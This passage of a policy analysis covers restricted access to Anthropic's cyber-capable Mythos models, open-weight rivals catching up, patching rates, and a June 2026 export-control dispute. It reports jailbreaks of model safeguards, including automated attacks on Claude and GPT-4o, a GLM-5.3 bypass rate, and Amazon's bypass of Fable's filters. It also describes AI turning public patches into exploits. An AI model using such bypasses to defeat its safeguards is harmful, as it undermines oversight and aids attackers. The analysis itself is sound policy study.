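OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, arrived within weeks. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a set of security tasks, where it scored 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, but a difference of one success means little with so few attempts. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

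A rival's model ends defenders' head start only to the extent that its safeguards fail. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for approved users, so attackers first had to get past those restrictions. If GPT-5.5 had given attackers everything Mythos Preview could do, the head start would have been too short to protect anyone whose updates take two months.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem because anyone can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the simulated network attack. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's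 testing body, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.2 also cost less to use, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on the tasks that both models always solved. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

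The developer, Z.ai, followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

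This estimate compares the best open model available in October with the closed models of March and April. But attackers could download GLM-5.3 in August, when those closed models were only four or five months old. The formula should use this shorter interval, because an attacker can start work on the day the weights come out.

It is debatable whether GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its conclusion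 also meant that Anthropic's own head start was over.

If GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, the length of the head start depended on when each defender got access:

| Who had Mythos Preview | Since | Approximate head start | Protected share with the illustrative r and L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 6 months | 55% |
| The first partners | 7 April | 4 to 5 months | 33% to 45% |
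| About 150 further organisations | 2 June at the earliest | Under 3 months | Under 18% |

The third group included providers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations in these industries often update their systems slowly, and they got the shortest head start. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated its forecast that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai had one in less than three months.

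A similar interval separated the next pair of models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5 had in June, though neither completed the hardest one. Open models seem to catch up sooner in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, but it used different tests, so the gap in cybersecurity may not be longer than the gap in general ability.

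In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users. Later evidence supports him on how soon attackers would catch up. But a restriction that lasts only five months can still be worthwhile if defenders fix a lot of software in that time. Each stronger restricted model also gives defenders a new head start on flaws that open models can't yet find.

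### The model and its harness

An attacker may not have to wait for an equally good model, because a harness, the software that gives a model tools and checks its results, can make up for some of a model's shortcomings. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on consumer hardware, look for nine weaknesses planted in a test program.

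The full harness searched the code for suspicious patterns, supplied a hand-made collection of exploits, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors as the program ran. With this help, the model found all nine weaknesses. The researchers then removed the hand-made components and let the model work on its own. It found none by the same standard, which required it to make the program crash. It found two by a looser standard, which required it to cite the right line of code.

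Opponents of restricted access can cite the first result, because a freely available model that is thousands of times cheaper to run than a frontier model did the whole job. An attacker with a good harness therefore doesn't need Mythos. Supporters can cite the second, because the free model could do almost nothing without components that skilled people had built for it. Mythos Preview let engineers with no security training get a working exploit overnight, so withholding it from the public denies that help to people who can't build such a harness.

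The experiment can't settle the argument, because nine planted weaknesses are a poor substitute for a browser with millions of lines of code. AgentFlow, a project Riegler and colleagues cite, is more worrying. It automatically searched for better harnesses for an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, and found ten zero-days in a real browser, two of them critical. But it used 192 GPUs for a week, which most criminals would struggle to get.

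Better harnesses therefore shorten defenders' head start over well-equipped attackers more than their head start over amateurs. Harnesses also help defenders, and Anthropic lets approved security teams use the tools that it and its partners built for Mythos Preview with its public models. Riegler and colleagues themselves consider restricting a model "necessary but not sufficient" and want whoever builds the harness to be responsible for assessing what the whole system can do.

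Their other experiment tested how easily attackers can get past a commercial model's safeguards. They sent 225 automatically generated attacks to Claude Sonnet 4, and another AI model judged that 40% had succeeded. A researcher who read those answers found nothing that would help anyone do harm. For GPT-4o, the researcher confirmed harmful content in 46% of cases. Both models are old, and only one person read the answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reported jailbreak ends defenders' head start.

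### What Glasswing's partners repaired

On 22 May, six and a half weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The update gives no total for how many of these the partners had fixed.

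Anthropic published more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table covers only serious vulnerabilities.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated as serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

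The stages don't line up exactly, because Anthropic sent some reports unreviewed to maintainers who had asked for them. Still, the count fell steeply, from 6,202 to 75. Anthropic had found flaws far faster than people could check them, and maintainers had patched only 14% of those it disclosed.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of r. Reviewers had confirmed 62% of the assessed reports as serious, so about 3,900 of the 6,202 are probably serious. Maintainers had patched 75, or 1.9% of that number. Anthropic's staff had used the model for about three months by then, which makes r roughly 0.0065, about a thirtieth of the illustrative value. It would be even lower if it counted the flaws that Mythos Preview had missed.

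This estimate comes from the slowest part of the programme. Anthropic expected many more patches because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days before it would publish a flaw. It also thought it had missed some unannounced fixes. But even if r rose tenfold, to 0.065, a five-month head start with a two-month installation delay would protect only about 18% of the flaws.

A constant share may also be the wrong assumption for overloaded maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to report bugs more slowly. If maintainers can fix only a fixed number of flaws a month, sending them more reports doesn't help. At 100 fixes a month, they would fix 300 of 3,900 flaws, or 8%, in the three useful months of a five-month head start.

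Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This is shorter than the other figures, but it probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which leaves out the slowest cases.

Companies that could assign paid staff did much better. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities that the company fixed in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. We can't calculate r from these figures because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had to begin with.

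Some of the quickest repairs used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, rather than Mythos Preview. Businesses using it through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. The company doesn't give the severity of those flaws, so the two programmes aren't directly comparable. But the number of people available to write fixes seems to have limited repairs more than the strength of the model did.

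This weakens the case for restricted access but doesn't defeat it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep attackers from getting a tool that could write exploits while maintainers worked through their reports. But most of the flaws it had found in open-source software still had not been fixed in May, and the first partners had only about three months left. In June the company said it would shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

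### Getting fixes installed

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. The library in the earlier example might wait months for a staff member or contractor to update its website's software. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it, to protect people who are slow to update.

In October 2026, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that some people spoke of a "Black October". One of them, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the disclosures as the point when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. He cited a report that emergency security teams were under strain, but thought this looked like the system working. He expected the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

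After a critical flaw becomes public, attackers have most of two months to exploit a site that waits that long to update, but little time if it updates within a day. An operator can also limit access to a site until it has installed the fix, which the formula leaves out. A run of disclosures doesn't show by itself whether defenders' head start worked, because either defenders or attackers could be finding more flaws.

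### Whether published fixes help attackers

Attackers have long studied patches because a fix shows where the software was weak, but few people used to have the skill to do it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's publicly available models could do some of the same work when the company turned off their safeguards.

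Open-weight models can now also turn public security fixes into working exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. The whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost over $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome but failed to compromise it.

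For the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. The researchers reported the flaw, and Mozilla patched it on 27 October. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

These results make the third column of the first table more important. With a three-month head start, users have installed fixes for 18% of the flaws, but another 27% have a published fix that users haven't installed. The formula counts that 27% as unfixed. Users with those flaws may be worse off than before the fix was published, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. A programme that produces many patches shortly before attackers get a capable model could therefore increase the danger to people who update slowly.

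To reduce this risk, Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and then release them quickly. This is fairly easy for a browser maker, but harder for open-source projects that develop their code in public and whose users install updates on their own schedules. Delaying a fix would also leave users exposed to any attacker who had already found the flaw.

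### Leaks from the restricted programme

An attacker who got into an approved account could use Mythos Preview's abilities immediately, and defenders would have no head start. Neither Anthropic's May update on Glasswing nor its June announcement mentions unauthorised use of the model. But both were progress reports, and neither describes an audit of who had used the accounts, so they don't rule it out.

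More partners can repair more software, but each one also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance each month of losing control of an account. Over five months, the chance that at least one account is lost is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A stolen account would do less harm than a published model, because Anthropic could close the account once it noticed the theft.

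A thief could also steal the list of unrepaired flaws. In May, it included 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed and 455 more that it had disclosed but maintainers hadn't patched.

### Defenders without access

Organisations outside the programme benefit when they install the partners' patches. They have no head start on software that no partner has checked, because they get a model like GLM-5.3 on the same day as attackers do.

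Some defenders have turned to open models because they couldn't use closed ones for their work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models blocked the investigation. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Fasano and colleagues, who criticised the release of GLM-5.3, agreed that its abilities could help defenders too.

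There is little sign so far that attackers have used such models much to find new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in zero-day use by mid-September. His best guess was that criminals could still make enough money from years-old flaws. Blanco cites Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

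A month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. But if Sanabria is right, most victims would gain more from installing old patches than from a longer head start on new flaws.

### What no study has measured

No published study has measured how many attacks Glasswing prevented, which would require knowing which of the repaired flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Researchers could partly test this by running GLM-5.3 on the program versions that were current in April and counting how many of the flaws found by Mythos Preview it also finds. If it found most of them, the patches would have closed holes that attackers could soon have discovered. The early patches would have mattered less so far if it found only a few, because attackers using GLM-5.3 would have missed most of those flaws anyway.

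Nobody has measured r either, because the total number of flaws in a large program is unknown. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches, and the same method could work here. If one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 appear in both, the program has about 400 flaws (100 × 80 ÷ 20). The method assumes that the searches are independent. But AI models tend to find the same easy flaws, so the estimate would be too low and the repair rate would look too high.

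The delay in installing patches would be easier to study, since researchers can often check from outside which version of a program a server runs. Anthropic counted the patches written, but nobody has published how many users had installed them by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

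## Who receives access and who decides

Organisations that had Mythos Preview in April 2026 got four or five months to repair their software before attackers could download a comparable model. So whoever chooses the users of a restricted model also chooses whose software gets repaired first. In April, Anthropic made that choice largely by itself. By the end of June, the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline and cleared selected organisations to use one of them again. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its next release to a small group at first.

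### How the companies choose

Anthropic selects Glasswing's members mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the roughly 150 organisations it added on 2 June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic's announcement does not list the requirements or name the organisations. It also does not mention any way for organisations that were left out to learn why or to appeal.

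The criterion makes sense for a programme with few places, because a repair to widely used software protects many people, but it does little for specialised software. Suppose a small company makes the account system that the town library and 200 other libraries use. An attack on that system could never affect 100 million people, so the company would probably not qualify, and Glasswing's partners would have no particular reason to look for the missing check.

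OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's newer verification programme take applications instead. An applicant who wrongly fails an identity check can submit better documents, but an organisation would find it much harder to contest OpenAI's judgement that it would do too little to strengthen cybersecurity.

Small security firms had little chance of joining Glasswing in April because it was for organisations that build or maintain critical software. They can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, and individuals can apply for its defensive level. From the start, open-source maintainers could ask to join Glasswing, and Anthropic lists them among its priorities for further expansion. Maintainers outside the programme still received its bug reports, but not the model that many partners used to write patches.

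Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Meta were not launch partners, but Google was. Madhavi Singh wrote in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She noted that Oracle was missing too. But Anthropic named only 11 of the organisations with access, so OpenAI, Meta or Oracle could have been among the 40 or so others.

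All 11 named partners were American. The June group came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic planned to expand access much further. Ten days later, the US government barred every foreign organisation from the new model.

### A small group or many verified users

A developer can check 50 organisations thoroughly, watch how they use the model and call someone if an account shows unusual activity. Large companies also have contracts and reputations to lose. Toh and Jain want every use of the most capable systems to be traceable to an accountable party, which is easier with fewer users. Having fewer users also means there are fewer accounts to steal.

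Limiting access to a small group makes misuse easier to trace but doesn't make the selection fairer. The group's members are accountable mainly to the developer. Nobody outside Anthropic reviewed its choice of partners in April, and an organisation that was attacked because it lacked access would struggle to prove that this was the cause.

The main argument for broader access is that so many people have software to defend. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The company took eight weeks to expand access from 50 organisations to 200. If it kept adding 150 every eight weeks, reaching even 100,000 would take about a century. Only a programme that verifies applicants in large numbers, or a model safe enough for general release, could reach that many soon enough to help.

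Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw attention to organisations with old systems and little money, which can't easily adopt AI defences even though they face attackers who use AI. Broad access alone wouldn't help them much. A hospital with no security staff gains nothing from permission to use Mythos, but it might benefit from a security company that has permission or a product that scans its code in the background.

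The case for limiting access to a small group is strongest for writing exploits, because Mythos Preview was far better at this than other models and a single dishonest user could do great harm. The case is weak for finding and repairing ordinary flaws, which publicly available models already did well. Developers can give different people permission for each kind of work, as Anthropic's verification programme now does to some extent.

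### The advantage given to partners

A company that can repair its product months before its competitors may also win customers from them. Singh argues that Glasswing could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. She sees a risk in two parts of the arrangement:

- The partners share technical information and best practices. Competitors who do this may start to behave alike in the market, and the Department of Justice considers that an exchange of information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price.
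- The partners have a model that others can't get. If they had agreed among themselves to keep others out, a court could treat this as a group boycott, which can be illegal whatever the reasons for it.

Singh's stronger example is CrowdStrike, which got access when smaller security companies did not. Security companies sell the ability to find and stop attacks, so a better model could improve the service itself. Her other example is Google, which can secure its browser before smaller competitors can secure theirs. This example is weaker because Mozilla also used an early version of Mythos Preview, and smaller browsers such as Brave and Opera are built on the open-source code behind Chrome, so they can adopt many of Google's repairs.

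The boycott argument depends on who decided whom to exclude. US law generally lets a single company choose its customers, and according to Anthropic's announcements, Anthropic chose the members. Singh treats the programme as joint action by its members, which is true of the information sharing but less clearly true of the selection. A court would want to know whether partners had any say over who else could join. Even if they did, it might accept the danger of misuse as a good reason for the restriction.

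Singh recommends finding out without a lawsuit, by asking the Department of Justice for a "business review letter". Companies describe a planned collaboration, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly cleared collaborations among several groups of medical suppliers. For Glasswing, it could examine how long the partners' exclusive access lasts, and whether they use the model only to secure their systems or also to improve what they sell. Such a letter doesn't rule out later action, but the process would have someone other than Anthropic and its partners review the terms.

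The advantage has shrunk since April because more organisations can apply and open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview. But each new restricted model creates it again, and companies that already have access are likely to get the new model first.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The government first intervened in who could use Mythos in April, when White House officials informally objected to Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access, and in June it used the law to intervene again.

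| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issued an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer sued the government |
| 26 June | Commerce allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
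| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to the public |

The order came as a surprise. The White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing only ten days earlier, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The US and British governments had also reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington.

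Shortly after the launch, Amazon reported to the government that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes.

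The rule affected American businesses with foreign employees. If a bank in New York employed a Canadian programmer whose code editor automatically sent requests to Fable, each request could count as an export to Canada, even if the programmer didn't know which model was answering. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the models and every foreign employee who might use one. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers this way at short notice, so it switched both models off.

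### The dispute over the facts

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the public account of the government's side given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the bypass as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon" and the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

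Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought the finding was minor because the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

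The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the bypass was, since weaker models could write the same exploit and the government's own testers rated Fable's safeguards highly. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes an unnamed security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the researchers behind them were asking what "normal defenders would ask AI."

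Officials did not have all this evidence on 12 June, however. A company with close ties to Anthropic had got past the filters within days of the launch, and it wasn't yet clear how much more the same method might unlock. Briefly suspending a new product also does less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals. These would have been reasonable grounds for acting quickly if the government had shown that serious harm was a real possibility, but it published no evidence of this.

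The bypass also does not seem to justify barring foreign partners from Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's filters, which blocked the cybersecurity abilities that approved Mythos users already had. Anthropic had vetted those users for that reason. The government seems to have come to a similar view, since it let some of them use Mythos again before it allowed Fable back.

A group of experts made a related complaint, quoted in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They said the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told IAPP that policymakers needed independent testing and shouldn't have to rely on companies' blog posts about their own tests.

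Some critics doubted that security was the real reason for the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The digital rights group EFF argued that the administration had repeatedly singled out one company. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other comparably capable models.

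Two weeks later, though, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the idea that it cared only about punishing Anthropic. But it treated the companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. Even if officials sincerely feared the bypass, the hostility between the administration and Anthropic may have made a compromise harder to reach on 12 June.

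### Whether using a model is an export

Export law lets the Commerce Department control "technology", including its release to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to apply these powers to an AI model and to treat remote use of the model as an export.

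Fable's customers never receive its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

The department could argue that a foreign competitor might distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releases to foreign nationals in the United States exempt finished programs, even though an expert can reconstruct their source code with a lot of work. By analogy, the mere possibility of copying a model shouldn't turn every answer into an export.

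Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. This fits the government's worry better. But the order covered all use of both models by foreigners, including harmless requests such as those for recipes, so the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

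One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with such abilities could be useful to foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that provision against all foreigners worldwide. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, but lawyers who wrote after reading it were more doubtful.

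Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on whether the order was lawful. Without a ruling, the department could send another company the same kind of letter, and that company would have to obey or risk penalties while it challenged the letter.

### The terms of return

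On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. On 30 June, when Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government to restore access for the rest, including the international partners.

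OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day. It described the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI had merely sent officials a list. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government had approved the partners. Either way, officials now had a part in choosing both companies' customers.

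Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The company trained a classifier to block the reported bypass, and on 30 June Anthropic announced several further commitments:

- It would give the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests.
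- It would tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared but voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic called these commitments partly a continuation of earlier work. It made them just as the controls ended, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to be agreeable. They may still be useful, particularly the promise to let the government test safeguards before a release. But Fable 5 had already been through a government review in June, and that review hadn't prevented the dispute.

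The government and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion. But a minor bypass could still score high for ease of use, and the proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores, so Sacks and Anthropic could have used the same criteria and still disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

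In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the wider problem is that the United States has no trusted, standard process for testing these models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a fault. Fable could already redirect flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a regulator with clear powers might have ordered Anthropic to redirect all security-related requests for two weeks. That would have annoyed security staff but left everyone else with a working model.

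### Depending on an American supplier

Foreign customers lost the models without warning and through no fault of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. Businesses usually plan for a supplier going bankrupt or having a technical failure. Here the supplier was working normally but was legally required to stop supplying them, so it couldn't fix the problem, and its customers usually had no contractual claim.

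At first, the government also made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The order worried governments outside Europe too, and Amodei attended a working lunch with G7 leaders to discuss it. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* described access to the strongest models as "a gated strategic resource", closed to people of the wrong nationality.

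Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one. Events support him on intent, since the order applied to Anthropic's own employees and ended within three weeks. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on the model would still have lost it, and a government planning its defences has to consider what a supplier's country can do as well as what it currently wants.

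Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe had been allied with Washington for decades and had received assurances, but assurances from a state that controls a vital service are never fully credible, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, at great expense.

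Few countries could build their own frontier AI the way Europe built Galileo, its alternative to GPS. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. At those rates, a budget that pays for a frontier model today would cover only 1/43 to 1/8 of the cost of one in three years.

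They recommend a mixture of cheaper measures:

- agreements with producing countries that guarantee access;
- domestic data centres that can run models built elsewhere;
- open-weight models as a reserve;
- shared computing and research among neighbouring countries;
- training and keeping skilled staff;
- ordinary security work, such as installing patches.

Keeping an open-weight model in reserve has become more useful since the June order. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the leading American models completed 28.5. By November, its successor was about as good at such attacks as Mythos 5 had been in June. Nobody can remotely disable a downloaded copy, so a country that had one would still have a capable model during another such order. But the best open models come from China, which could stop its companies from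 publishing new ones. A country would also need enough chips to run the models.

An American order can help Chinese developers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of losing access may build on Chinese AI instead. The United States would then lose both the business and the ability to monitor how people use the models.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and missing updates, so the danger shouldn't be exaggerated. But a country will become more exposed if its defenders come to depend on models they can use only with a foreign government's approval.

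### Access by user or by capability

Glasswing is an example of differential access, in which defenders get a capability earlier than others or with fewer restrictions. The developer looks at who the user is and what they intend to do. Toh and Jain propose starting with the system instead, and giving more access to it the less harm it could do.

| Tier | Purpose | Who could use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
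| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks on stronger systems | Open or restricted |
| 3 | The most capable systems | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need, whose use is logged | Never downloadable |

A regulator would judge each system on its capability, its independence from human supervision, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. It would then assign the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

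Toh and Jain's scheme would prevent some mistakes that differential access allows. A developer deciding which users to trust may overlook the danger of releasing the model at all, and the scheme would withhold frontier weights from everyone, including trusted users. It would also take the decision away from the company that earns money from the model. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body to either developers or legislators, because developers can't check themselves and legislation is slow.

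However, the scheme would be much more restrictive than current practice. Claude Fable 5.2 would probably fall in Tier 3 because it can run long agent tasks, regardless of what its security filters block. Its ordinary customers, such as the programmer who wants the library's website to load faster, would then have to belong to a vetted organisation to use it. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos avoids this by restricting only particular kinds of work.

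Capability levels also go out of date. Within months, the Chinese company Z.ai published a model comparable to Mythos Preview. If a regulator had then kept Mythos Preview in the top tier, its rules would have burdened Anthropic's customers while attackers used Z.ai's model freely. Toh and Jain want the criteria to come from an international standards body like the one that sets technical standards for the internet. The internet body can't compel anyone to follow its standards, and Z.ai would have a commercial reason to ignore the criteria.

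The proposals work better together. A regulator could decide which systems need controls based on their capability, and who may use those systems based on each user's identity and purpose. Someone would still need the legal authority to enforce those decisions.

### Who could block a release

As of December 2026, the US government has no general legal power to approve AI models. The table compares voluntary arrangements, existing laws and bills before Congress. The details of the bills come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

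| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the June executive order | Voluntary | Only the developer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Only the developer |
| US export controls | In force, but their reach over remote use is disputed | The Commerce Department, for foreign users |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
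| MONITOR Act | Bill | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, within the EU |

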